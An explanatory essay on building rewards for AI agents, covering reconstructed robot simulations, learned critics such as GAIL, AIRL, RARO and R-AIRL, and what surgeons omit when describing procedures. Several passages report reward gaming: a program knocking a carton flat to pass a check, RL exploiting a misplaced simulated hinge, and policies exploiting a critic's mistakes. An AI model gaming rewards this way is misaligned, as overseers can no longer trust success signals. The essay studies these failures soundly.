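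Sun and colleagues did not run the whole system without the check. The closest evidence comes from scenes they damaged on purpose. The agent practised in a damaged scene, and the researchers then tested its program in the undamaged one. Where the table below gives three figures, they come from separate runs.

| Task | Before practice | Undamaged scene | Objects 10% too large | Objects 20% too large | Table 2 cm too low |
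|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 78% | 100% | 78% | 78% | 94% |
| Tower | 42% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Mug | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cups | 18% | 96% | 18%, 98%, 98% | 8%, 82%, 100% | 18%, 20%, 18% |

Most of the damage made little difference, because the agent tended to write code that measured an object's position instead of relying on a fixed height. The failure with the cups is more worrying. With the table too low, the first program happened to release the cup at the right height and succeeded in 98% of practice attempts, so the agent found almost nothing to fix. The high practice score was not evidence that the scene was right.

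In another test, the researchers added errors in size, table height or camera position to scenes and ran finished programs in them. Sixteen of the 42 errors cut the success rate to 50% or less, and the check flagged 13 of those. It also flagged 21 of the 26 errors that did much less harm. These false alarms are probably acceptable, since reconstructing a scene again is less wasteful than practicing in a misleading one.

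### What the recording can't show about mass and friction

If a gripper presses on each side of a 200-gram mug with 10 newtons of force, friction can support up to 2 × μ × 10 newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the gripper and the mug. The mug weighs about 2 newtons, so it stays in the gripper whenever μ is above roughly 0.1. A recording of the lift would look the same whether μ was 0.4 or 0.8, and whether the mug's mass was 200 or 600 grams.

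The check therefore missed every change to mass or friction that Sun and colleagues tried. Cutting friction to 30% of its standard value did little harm, but tripling the mass made the programs for the mug and the drawer fail. The researchers then had the agent practise in four versions of each scene with randomly chosen mass and friction. Success with the heavy mug rose from 10% to 100%, but success with the heavy drawer stayed at 0%.

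This technique, domain randomisation, replaces an unknown value with a range that should contain it. OpenAI kept widening the range while training a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, according to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*. Domain randomisation works when one way of moving succeeds across the whole range. A firmer grip might hold both a light mug and a heavy one, but Sun and colleagues think the heavy drawer needs a different kind of contact.

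Other movements provide more information about an object's physical properties. For example, if a block sliding at 1 metre per second stops after 17 centimetres, its coefficient of friction is μ = v² / (2gd), or about 0.3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent tried different values in a simulator until the simulated motion matched a video. In seven tests of friction, bounciness and pendulum length, its estimates were off by 4.2%, compared with 119.4% for the simulator's default values and 25.0% for handbook values chosen by a language model. The block's mass still can't be estimated from the video, because it cancels out of the sliding formula. But demonstrators who know that their recording will be used to build an environment could at least push the cup first, so that its friction can be estimated.

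### When the final state is a poor definition of success

Sun and colleagues' carton task shows why it matters to read the final state correctly. A program that knocked the carton flat scored 100% under the criterion "carton on box", but 0% when the criterion also required the carton to stand upright, as in the demonstration. This was the only task where the person's confirmation changed the criterion. The last frame also shows the carton's exact position and which way its label faces, and someone has to decide that these don't matter.

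Some tasks can't be judged from the final state alone. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) includes a task where the robot must lift a piece of jelly, return it and let go without damaging it at any point. If the jelly ends up where it began, a robot that never moved would pass a check of the jelly's final position. *FM-VLA* (2026) requires an exact number of audible clicks or wipes, and a bowl wiped twice may look much like one wiped three times. Order and route can matter as well. In *RobotWorld* (2026), a robot required to reverse into a parking space and stay within a boundary fails if it breaks either rule on the way, even if it ends up parked correctly.

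Force is harder to check because a camera may not show it. *TORL-VLA* (2026) lists a half-closed latch and an egg held too tightly among the failures that can look close to success. The simulator can report forces at every moment, so a verifier can use them. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), which teaches a robot hand from one video of a person, counts a grasping task as successful only if the object rose by more than 5 centimetres and the hand's contact force is below 0.1 newtons at the end. *TwinBridge* (2026) uses contact and alignment in the simulator to train a model that rewards progress based on images.

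These checks still need limits, which a successful demonstration doesn't provide. If the egg doesn't break, the grip was gentle enough, but we can't tell how much harder the robot could have squeezed. The simulated force also depends on mass and friction, which the builder had to guess.

### What has changed since 2024

RialTo, an earlier system described in *Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (Li, Torne and colleagues, 2024), also moved from a real scene to a simulated one and back. A person scanned the scene with a phone app or similar tool, cut the scan into separate objects and marked where parts such as drawers could move, which took about 15 minutes of active work. The researchers wrote the reward by hand, giving credit only when the scene reached the goal, and used the same mass and friction for every object.

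RL in the simulator was much faster with the objects' exact positions, but the real recordings didn't include them. The researchers therefore trained a policy to copy the real demonstrations, ran it in the simulator and kept 15 successful attempts, for which the simulator provided every position. RL then improved on these attempts, with an extra term in the objective that favoured staying close to them.

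In the main experiment, which used 15 simulated and 15 real demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded in 91% of real trials with objects in new positions and in 75% when people also disturbed the scene. A policy that only copied 15 real demonstrations succeeded in 25% and 5%, respectively. RL without demonstrations failed completely on three of five tasks. On another, it learned to open a toaster by pushing on the bottom, which worked only because the simulated hinge was slightly out of place.

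RESET has an agent do the modelling, takes the criterion from the demonstration, and tests the scene before practice. It produces a readable program instead of a neural network. But a person still confirms the criterion, and the standard values for mass and friction are guesses.

An exact copy of the scene may not always be necessary. In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent looked through a large set of recordings and built 15 related tasks, such as closing a drawer, without reproducing the original rooms. People checked its success tests. With seven existing tasks added, success in simulation rose from 28.6% after the first round of practice to 95.0% after 15 rounds, and the robot then completed all 30 real trials on three tasks. But Li and colleagues had found that, for one particular drawer, practice on a copy of it led to 90% success, compared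 with 10% after practice on four other drawers. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues' agent was improving general skills that include locating the objects.

### One demonstration or thousands of hours

The main alternative is to collect a very large number of recordings of people operating robots and train a policy to copy them. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in September 2026 that ABC-130K was the largest open collection of this kind. It has only 3,553 hours for 195 tasks, an average of about 18 hours per task (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, 2026).

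Prices for such recordings vary widely. A Chinese news article on the hidden costs of robot data, *具身数采隐性账本高昂* (喻, 2026), gives a price of 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, or very roughly $70 to $140. The San Francisco company Encord charges up to $1,000 an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026). At these prices, 18 hours would cost about $1,300 to $18,000, and a collection the size of ABC-130K about $250,000 to $3.6 million.

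RESET's practice used about 30 million tokens for each task on each robot, which would cost $150 at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens. Building the scene costs extra. Gu and colleagues' agent used between 13.9 and 28.1 million tokens to build one for cutting a lemon. Even if the total were several times higher, it would be much less than the price of 18 hours of recordings.

Allshire and colleagues' recordings, however, train one policy for many tasks, including folding boxes and pulling credit cards out of wallets, while RESET produces a program for one task and can't yet handle cloth or throwing. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed doubted that simulation would be enough for handling objects. But training on many hours of recordings doesn't guarantee reliability either. When Allshire and colleagues compared model designs trained on 7,000 hours, the best one cleared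 plastic bottles into a bin in 73.5% of trials and turned mugs the right way up in 2%.

A robot that copies demonstrations also picks up the demonstrators' habits. 喻 describes a parcel-handling robot that hesitated because some of its operators had hesitated. It stopped after the fastest operator recorded several hundred new examples. A slow demonstration should do less harm in RESET, because the agent never copies the demonstrated movement.

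Some companies are still pursuing large amounts of data. Generalist AI wants 500,000 hours recorded by people wearing robot-like grippers, about 140 times as much as ABC-130K, according to The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?*. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Vedder argues for combining the approaches, starting with large-scale imitation and then using RL in simulations rebuilt from real scenes.

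Gu and colleagues tested a small version of this combination. A policy that copied 60 real demonstrations inserted a peg in 66.7% of real trials. Further practice on the real robot raised this to 86.7%, and the same amount of practice in their rebuilt scene raised it to 100%. The quality of the scene mattered. For a task with gears, another reconstruction method left out the teeth, and the robot's success rate went from 43.3% before practice in that scene to 40.0% after.

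## Expert answers: training a critic to serve as the reward

A program can check whether an apple is in a bowl in a simulated scene, but not whether the refund clerk's two-line apology was a good one, although the shop may have thousands of good apologies on file. Essays, financial analyses and poems also have plenty of expert answers but no verifier for a new one. One solution is to train a second model, called a critic or discriminator, to tell the expert's work from the agent's. The agent earns a reward when the critic misclassifies its work as the expert's.

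### Rewarding the agent for passing as the expert

Classic inverse reinforcement learning has to train an agent afresh each time it adjusts the reward. This is slow, and unnecessary if the aim is only to act like the expert, as Ho and Ermon (2016) argued in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their method, known as GAIL, trains the agent and the discriminator side by side:

1. The agent attempts the task with its current policy.
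2. The discriminator, a neural network, receives pairs of a state and an action from the expert's recordings and from the agent's attempts. Training improves its guesses about where each pair came from.
3. The agent earns more for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the expert, and an RL update makes those pairs more likely.
4. The cycle repeats with the updated agent.

The best possible discriminator gives each pair this probability of having come from the expert:

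D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

Here ρ_E is the density of the pair in the expert's behaviour, meaning how often the expert is in state s and takes action a, and ρ_π is its density in the agent's. If the densities are 0.6 and 0.2, D is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The log-odds, log(D / (1 − D)), are log 3, or about 1.1. (Ho and Ermon's own discriminator gives the probability that the pair came from the agent, so their formulas are the mirror image of these.)

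Abbeel and Ng's method compared the expert and the agent on features an engineer had chosen. In GAIL, the network can detect any difference between them, and the agent can eliminate every difference only by taking the same actions in the same states as often as the expert does.

This also reduces the drift that affects behaviour cloning. When a refund agent mistypes an order number while training with GAIL, it reaches the "no order found" page. The expert never visits that page, so a good discriminator assigns a near-zero probability that the visit came from the expert, and the agent learns to avoid the actions that led there.

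Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using trained policies rather than people as the experts. On the harder tasks it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. But GAIL needed about as much practice in the environment as ordinary RL with the true reward, and on a simple reaching task behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations.

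### Recovering a reward that outlasts the training

Once the agent matches the expert, the two densities are equal everywhere and D is 0.5 for every state-action pair. The log-odds are then zero, so an agent trained from scratch on the finished discriminator would receive the same reward whatever it did. GAIL therefore produces a policy but not a reusable reward function.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward remains. Their method, AIRL, uses the agent's own probability of taking the action, π(a | s), which is already known:

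D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

The network learns only f. When the agent matches the expert, D is again 0.5, which now requires exp(f) to equal π(a | s). If the expert turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, f is log 0.8 (about −0.22) for left and log 0.2 (about −1.61) for right. So f still ranks left above right, even though the discriminator can no longer distinguish the agent from the expert.

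This ranking holds only in the environment where the agent trained. If left was the better turn because the right-hand passage was blocked, f will favour left even after someone moves the wall. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The first part, g, depends only on the current state. The second has the form of the adjustments, such as a bonus for moving towards a goal, that Ng, Harada and Russell had shown to leave the best policy unchanged. It can absorb the advice about which way to go in this particular environment. After training, the researcher discards h and keeps g. g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable effects, and the environment's states are sufficiently connected.

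In one test, the researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on the recovered reward learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward and −58.8 for a GAIL policy transferred unchanged. The recovered reward was therefore useful in the new body, but much less so than the true reward. Making the reward depend only on states lowered the score from 1,839.8 to 891.9 on a running task where the environment stayed the same.

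Albaba, Christen and colleagues (2024), in *RILe*, object to using the discriminator as the reward at all, arguing that it checks only whether the learner's behavior resembles the expert's and doesn't show which partial improvements to work on first. They instead train a separate agent to set the reward as the learner progresses.

### A critic that compares two answers

Expert answers usually come without the reasoning behind them, which creates a further difficulty when training a language model that reasons before answering. The model could reach the same answer through countless chains of thought, so training can't directly maximise the answer's total probability. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) instead uses a critic, in a method called RARO. The policy can reason in any way, and the critic receives only its final answer.

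RARO starts from a result about RL with a penalty for straying from the original model. Under a reward r, the best policy is

π*(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) × exp(r(a, q) / β) / Z(q)

where q is the question, a is the answer, π_ref is the original model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.5, for example, raising an answer's reward by 1 makes it about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. To make the expert's answers as probable as possible under this policy, training has to raise the reward for expert answers and lower it for the policy's own, much as Ziebart and colleagues did with taxi routes.

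In the simplest version, the critic judges one answer at a time. This becomes unstable as the policy improves, because the critic ends up guessing and its guesses become the reward. Cai and colleagues therefore show the critic two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy, without revealing which is which. The critic reasons about them and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. These are the rewards for the mathematical tasks:

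| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The critic gets a reward of 0.55 for declaring a tie. If it is 70% sure which answer is the expert's, it should pick that answer, because its average reward is then 0.7. If it can only guess, picking gives it 0.5 on average, so it should declare a tie. Ties also make the policy's rewards less random. Suppose all 16 of the policy's attempts at a question are as good as the expert's answer. A critic that guessed would reward about half of them, and the policy would learn from noise. If the critic declares 16 ties, every attempt gets the same reward, 0.6, and the policy doesn't change. In one training run, the critic settled into declaring ties about 70% of the time.

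The policy and the critic are the same language model with different instructions, and each training batch contains outputs from both. Half of the critic's examples come from a store of all the policy's earlier answers. Without this store, the policy cycled through a set of tricks, returning to each one after the critic had forgotten it. The critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually output only ties. A critic that gave verdicts without reasoning first also ended up outputting only ties.

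Cai and colleagues measured the effect of each part by removing it and retraining a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 maths problems.

| Version of RARO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason | 35.9% |
| No store of earlier answers | 35.4% |

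A version without the store did no better than simply copying the expert answers, which scored 35.7%. The scores have a standard deviation of about two points, so it is uncertain whether sharing one model helps.

### How close the critic comes to a real verifier

The researchers used two tasks besides DeepMath. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the expert answers. For poetry, they took about 40,000 published poems, had GPT-5 write a prompt for each, and treated the original poem as the expert answer. Of the three tasks, poetry is the only one whose expert answers clearly come from human experts.

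RARO didn't use verifiers in its rewards, but the mathematical tasks do have them, so the critic could be compared with a real verifier. The "best alternative" column shows the highest score among four other ways of using the expert answers, including copying them and rewarding the model for reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable.

| Task and model size | Before training | Best alternative | RARO | RL with a verifier |
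|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO achieved 94% of the verifier's improvement on Countdown, but only 55% to 60% on DeepMath. This is probably because anyone can check a Countdown answer with a little arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. If the critic can't solve the problem, it can't reliably tell which of two answers is right.

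RARO also taught the model to search by trial and error, which the expert answers didn't show. Asked to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6, the trained model tried 19 combinations, noted that each was too high or too low, and then found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). The model trained to copy answers didn't search like this, and its accuracy stayed at 40.7% regardless of the token limit. The RARO model's accuracy rose from 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens to 61.3% with a limit of 4,096.

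RARO takes longer to train than RL with a verifier. Each training step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and RARO needed more steps because the critic first had to learn to judge answers.

Mathematics is also a favourable test because a correct answer to a DeepMath problem will usually match the expert's, so the critic can declare a tie by checking that the two agree. Poetry is harder to judge this way, since two good poems on the same subject have almost nothing in common. On 256 new prompts, GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poem to the published one 25.0% of the time after RARO, compared with 5.9% after copying and 1.2% before training. This is a large gain, but the judge was another language model, and rewards and scores swung up and down during training. Cai and colleagues are unsure how much of this fluctuation reflects the variety of good poems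 and how much is harmful instability.

### Keeping the critic from learning style

An expert and a language model usually write differently. The expert might write two lines of working, while the model opens with "First, let's find the total". A critic could tell their answers apart by the opening alone, and the agent would then learn to write tersely whether or not its arithmetic was right.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by changing the critic's task to separating good reasoning from bad. Their method, R-AIRL, needs demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning as well as the answer. It labels the policy's reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's answer, and as bad otherwise. It also makes bad examples from the expert's text by changing a number or an arithmetic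 sign, or by swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For medical and scientific questions, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to each wrong option.

As an invented example, suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 eggs and four eggs break.

| Reasoning | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 4 = 32. | Expert | Good |
| First, let's find the total. 3 × 12 = 36. Taking away 4 leaves 32. | Policy | Good |
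| First, let's find the total. 3 × 12 = 36. Adding 4 gives 40. | Policy | Bad |
| 3 × 12 = 36. 36 + 4 = 32. | Expert's text with one sign changed | Bad |

Each style now appears under both labels. A critic that relied on the chatty opening would get two of the four wrong, so it has to judge by the arithmetic instead.

Fanconi and colleagues tested this on grade-school maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the critic simply separated expert from policy, the trained model solved 31% of the problems. When they labelled solutions by agreement with the expert's answer, it solved 56%. Adding the altered expert text left accuracy at 56% to 58% but improved the critic. The chance that it scored a random correct solution above a random incorrect one was 62% with the simple split, 77% with answer agreement and 85% with all the alterations. The correlation between reward and correctness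 rose from 0.18 to 0.54, while the correlation with format fell sharply, to 0.11.

The labels remain crude. Reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck counts as good, and a solution with one slip in its last line counts as bad throughout. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it would not work for the clerk's apology, which could be written well in many different ways. On tasks that do have comparable answers, checking agreement with the expert's answer is very close to ordinary verification.

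### Scoring every word of the reasoning

The R-AIRL critic can give a score to each token of the reasoning. If D is the critic's probability that the reasoning up to token y_t is good, the reward is

r(y_t) = log D(y_t) − log(1 − D(y_t))

A probability of 0.75 gives about 1.1, as before, and a probability of 0.1 gives about −2.2. The researchers compared critics that scored only the last token, every fifteenth token or every token.

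A critic that scores every token can show where reasoning went wrong. Fanconi and colleagues took correct maths solutions, changed one sign or number in each, and looked for the largest drop in the score. The drop fell within one token of the change in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the critics had been trained on the same kinds of change, so a natural mistake, such as misreading the question, may be harder to find.

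The most fine-grained scores, however, were the least reliable training signal. One model solved 85.8% of the maths problems after training with a score for only the last token, and 38.4% after training with a score for every token. The researchers think that more scores give the critic's mistakes more influence over the policy. Their training procedure also discards much of the detail, since it averages the scores for each solution and applies the same advantage to every token in that solution.

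The table gives average accuracy for three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the critic that scores only the last token.

| Training | Grade-school maths | Science and general knowledge | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying expert reasoning | 71.1% | 49.7% | 70.8% |
| RL with the critic | 85.6% | 49.1% | 71.2% |
| RL with a verifier | 88.0% | 53.0% | 74.6% |

Fanconi and colleagues emphasise that the critic beat copying in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject, but the averages show a clear benefit only in maths. Even there, the comparison leaves out the models' scores before training, so some of the gap may exist because copying made the models worse, as Qu and colleagues found with human solutions to harder problems. The verifier did better than the critic in all nine combinations, so where a verifier exists, the case for a learned critic rests on what it can do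 after training, when there is no expert answer to compare with.

One such use is choosing among several answers. When each model wrote 16 answers to a question, taking the one with the highest reward was better than taking one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17 percentage points, for the model damaged by training with the finest scores, but that model still did much worse than the one trained by copying. With many answers to choose from, taking the most common answer worked better than taking the one with the highest reward, and weighting each answer's vote by its reward worked best.

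Cai and colleagues' critic can also select one of the policy's answers by comparing them in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers per question, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. Neither answer in each comparison came from the expert, so the critic must have learned something about correctness as well as how experts write.

### When the agent's answer is better than the expert's

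Training a critic to recognise the expert's work does not teach it to favour work that is better than the expert's. Suppose the best apology to a customer explains what went wrong with the delivery, but busy clerks include an explanation only 1% of the time, while the agent includes one 9% of the time. The best discriminator gives an apology with an explanation a probability of 0.01/0.10, or 0.1, of coming from a clerk. The log-odds are −2.2, whether the explanation makes the apology better or worse.

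The comparison in RARO doesn't remove this problem. Cai and colleagues describe their critic as deciding which answer is better, but its reward depends only on picking the expert's. If the policy writes a better poem than the expert and the critic can tell which poem is the policy's, the critic earns the full reward by rejecting the better poem. The researchers didn't test this directly. GPT-5 preferred a quarter of the trained model's poems, which suggests that the method doesn't hold every answer below the expert's level, but those poems may have been good despite the critic. R-AIRL explicitly penalizes a correct answer when the expert is wrong, because the answer disagrees with the expert's.

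The agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* could surpass its demonstrators because the game's score rewarded the extra diamonds. A critic's only standard of quality is the demonstrations, so it is safest to use when the experts are much better than the agent and becomes unreliable as the agent approaches their level.

### Using the critic on another model

A reward that works only for the policy it trained with would have to be rebuilt for each new model. To test whether critics transfer, Fanconi and colleagues used critics built on two other models to choose among answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned by copying. They also tested each critic on subjects it hadn't trained on. Accuracy improved in all 18 combinations, by about 2 to 13 percentage points.

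However, choosing among 16 existing answers is much easier for a critic than serving as a reward. Training pushes an agent toward answers that score well, including ones that exploit the critic's mistakes. In some of Fanconi and colleagues' own runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy did not, even though the critic was still learning. A fixed critic could not adapt to a new policy that exploited its mistakes. The convincing test would be to freeze a critic, train a different model on its rewards and check the answers independently, as Fu and colleagues did with the ant.

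The RARO critic would be hard to freeze for another reason. Cai and colleagues report that it may prefer very different answers at different stages of training. The critic writes out reasons for its verdicts, but the researchers could not extract a short, stable list of criteria from those reasons. A builder who wants to know what earns a high reward would still have to ask the experts.

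## Surgeons' accounts of their own work: what experts leave unsaid

Experts can tell a builder things that no recording shows, such as how late a parcel has to be before the shop owes a refund. But they leave out much of what they know when they explain their work, even when they try to be thorough. Maura Sullivan, Richard Clark and colleagues at the University of Southern California measured what surgeons leave out by comparing their own accounts of a procedure with fuller lists from cognitive task analysis. This family of methods uses structured interviews to find out what an expert notices, decides and does at each stage of a task.

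### Three good teachers and a colonoscopy

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons who were known in their department as outstanding teachers. Each performed a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, while teaching it to a junior doctor. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and describe every step and decision. Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and tried to add anything they had left out.

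An interviewer then reviewed the films and questioned each surgeon about the decisions behind the actions. The researchers used these interviews to compile a list of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, then compared both lists with what each surgeon had said while teaching. They scored the steps twice, first giving credit for naming a step, then giving credit only for explaining how to do it.

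| Surgeon | Steps named | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others. Only 16 fits the percentages, so the three surgeons probably described seven, four and six of the 16 decisions, and omitted about 65% on average.

The difference between naming a step and explaining how to do it matters to anyone writing a reward. "Pass through splenic flexure" names a step at a sharp bend in the bowel but doesn't tell a learner how to get the camera around it. One of the listed decisions is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm, and a film of only harmless pushes doesn't show that limit.

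### Two emergency operations

Researchers at the same university repeated the test on the cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon cuts an opening in the front of the neck so the patient can breathe. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), they filmed three experts teaching the procedure, interviewed them, and recruited three more surgeons for interviews to help establish a reference list. On average, the experts omitted the following shares of that list while teaching.

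| Kind of item | Items on the list | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The surgeons explained how to perform only 13% of the actions. Overall, they covered about 40% of the 46 items while teaching. In the interview, they covered 44% before any specific questions and 66% with them. The questions added 11 items to the 20 that the average surgeon had remembered unaided, but a third of the list was still missing.

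Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary tube that restores blood flow through an injured artery in the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory and left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Five others had surgical instruments and visual aids, which helped them describe the steps more completely. The tenth surgeon, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview and gave an account about 70% more complete and accurate than the others'. Because only one surgeon had this interview, some of the difference could come from the surgeon instead of the method.

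The review *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* states that medical experts typically fail to describe 70% of critical decisions. The surgical evidence doesn't support such a general claim. Each figure above comes from only three or four surgeons, and one is based on a list of only five decisions. All three studies found large gaps, but their size could easily differ in another hospital or profession.

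### Who decides what the full list contains

An omission rate also depends on the list it is measured against. Sullivan and colleagues found no established standard for colonoscopy, so they built their list from interviews with the three surgeons they were testing. One analyst conducted the interviews, and nobody checked whether a second analyst would have produced the same list.

Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, describe a more careful procedure for the cricothyrotomy:

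1. Interview six trauma surgeons separately about the goal, the equipment, the reasons for and against operating, each action and decision, and the standards for doing it well. For each decision, ask which conditions lead to which choice.
2. Write up each interview and send it back to that surgeon for correction.
3. Merge the six corrected accounts into one document.
4. Send the merged document to all six for another round of revision.

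Other teams settle the list in similar ways. The meta-analysis *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* found that three of seven teams used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires and see the group's answers between rounds. The other four circulated documents or held discussions.

A list drawn from more experts is more complete. If each surgeon mentioned 66% of the items when questioned, and the omissions were independent, three surgeons would together miss 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34, or about 4%. But experts with the same training probably overlook many of the same things, and if items are missing from the list because nobody mentioned them, the published omission rates are too low. The rates could also be too high, because a merged list may include one surgeon's preferences, and a colleague who works differently would then seem to have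 forgotten them.

### Why the gaps appear

Sullivan and colleagues attribute these omissions to practice. A beginner performs a procedure by recalling facts about it. After years of repetition, the steps merge into a fast routine that needs little conscious attention, and the expert can no longer easily report the decisions in it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and called this kind of knowledge tacit.

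However, the surgeons supplied many of the missing items when asked. They must therefore have been able to recall some of what they had left out, but it hadn't come to mind.

Experts may also leave out what seems too obvious to mention, which education researchers call the expert blind spot. According to a University of British Columbia summary, a pilot study by Walker and von Bergmann (2015) found signs of it in dental teaching and suggested that students who had already learned a procedure could help to teach it. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) distinguishes between an expert's possible inability to state the reasons for an action and the possibility of misjudging what a novice understands. Sullivan and colleagues twice asked their surgeons to be thorough so that they wouldn't simplify on purpose, but that request doesn't help with actions that surgeons no longer think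 of as steps.

Talking while operating is also distracting, but the cricothyrotomy results suggest that distraction was a minor cause of the omissions, since the experts covered 40% of the list while teaching and only 44% when they sat down with an interviewer.

Finally, some decisions may not have come up. A surgeon who finds no polyps has little reason to explain which kind of wire loop removes them best, and Sullivan and colleagues accept that a more difficult patient might have prompted fuller descriptions. Researchers can simulate emergencies that call for such decisions. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues used interviews to study the decisions of 102 anaesthetists who had worked through four simulated emergencies.

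Asking more questions also risks leading people to invent reasons. In a 1977 experiment reported by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position. A surgeon knows far more about surgery than a shopper does about stockings, but a surgeon's plausible explanation could still be wrong about what guided their actions. Getting more reasons from an interview doesn't rule this out.

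### The bottleneck in expert systems

AI researchers had run into this problem in the 1970s, when they began to build expert systems, programs that reasoned with if-then rules. Engineers wrote the rules after long conversations with specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford by Edward Shortliffe and colleagues, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. One rule covered patients with a primary infection of the blood. If the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, the rule counted this as evidence of strength 0.7, on a scale up to 1, for a type of bacterium called *Bacteroides*.

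Getting such rules out of specialists took longer than writing the software that applied them. Edward Feigenbaum, also at Stanford, called this the bottleneck of knowledge acquisition, and others adopted the term. INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosing diseases in internal medicine, had taken about 15 person-years of work by 1982.

Randall Davis tried to reduce the work with a program called TEIRESIAS. A doctor who disagreed with MYCIN's conclusion about a patient could use it to trace the rules that had led to that conclusion, then correct one or add another. The doctor had to explain only what was wrong with one conclusion, rather than recite everything relevant about infections.

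Other researchers inferred rules from examples instead of interviewing experts. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky had a program infer rules for diagnosing soybean diseases from several hundred diagnosed plants. Its rules identified diseases in new plants more accurately than the rules a plant pathologist had given them. Such results helped turn the field towards learning from examples. But the soybean examples were labelled with the correct diagnosis, while a recording of a refund shows only what one clerk did, which may have been wrong.

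### Asking questions about the recording

When designing a reward, interviews are most useful for details that recordings capture poorly. A film of a cricothyrotomy shows one cut of, say, 2 centimetres. The checklist that Campbell and colleagues derived from their interviews specifies a vertical cut of 1.5 to 2.5 centimetres, so a verifier could accept 1.8 and reject 4. The surgeons also explained when not to operate, which a film of a successful operation can't show. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from two societies of endoscopic surgeons, also has interviewers ask about errors and examples of poor performance at every step. These examples are as necessary for building a verifier as examples of good performance.

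The recording gives the interviewer something specific to ask about. In the refund example, an interviewer could stop the video when the clerk opens the tracking page and ask what the clerk is looking for, what would have led to a refusal, and whether the shop requires the check or the clerk does it from habit. If the clerk answers that a parcel has to be at least three days late, the builder can create a case on each side of that threshold.

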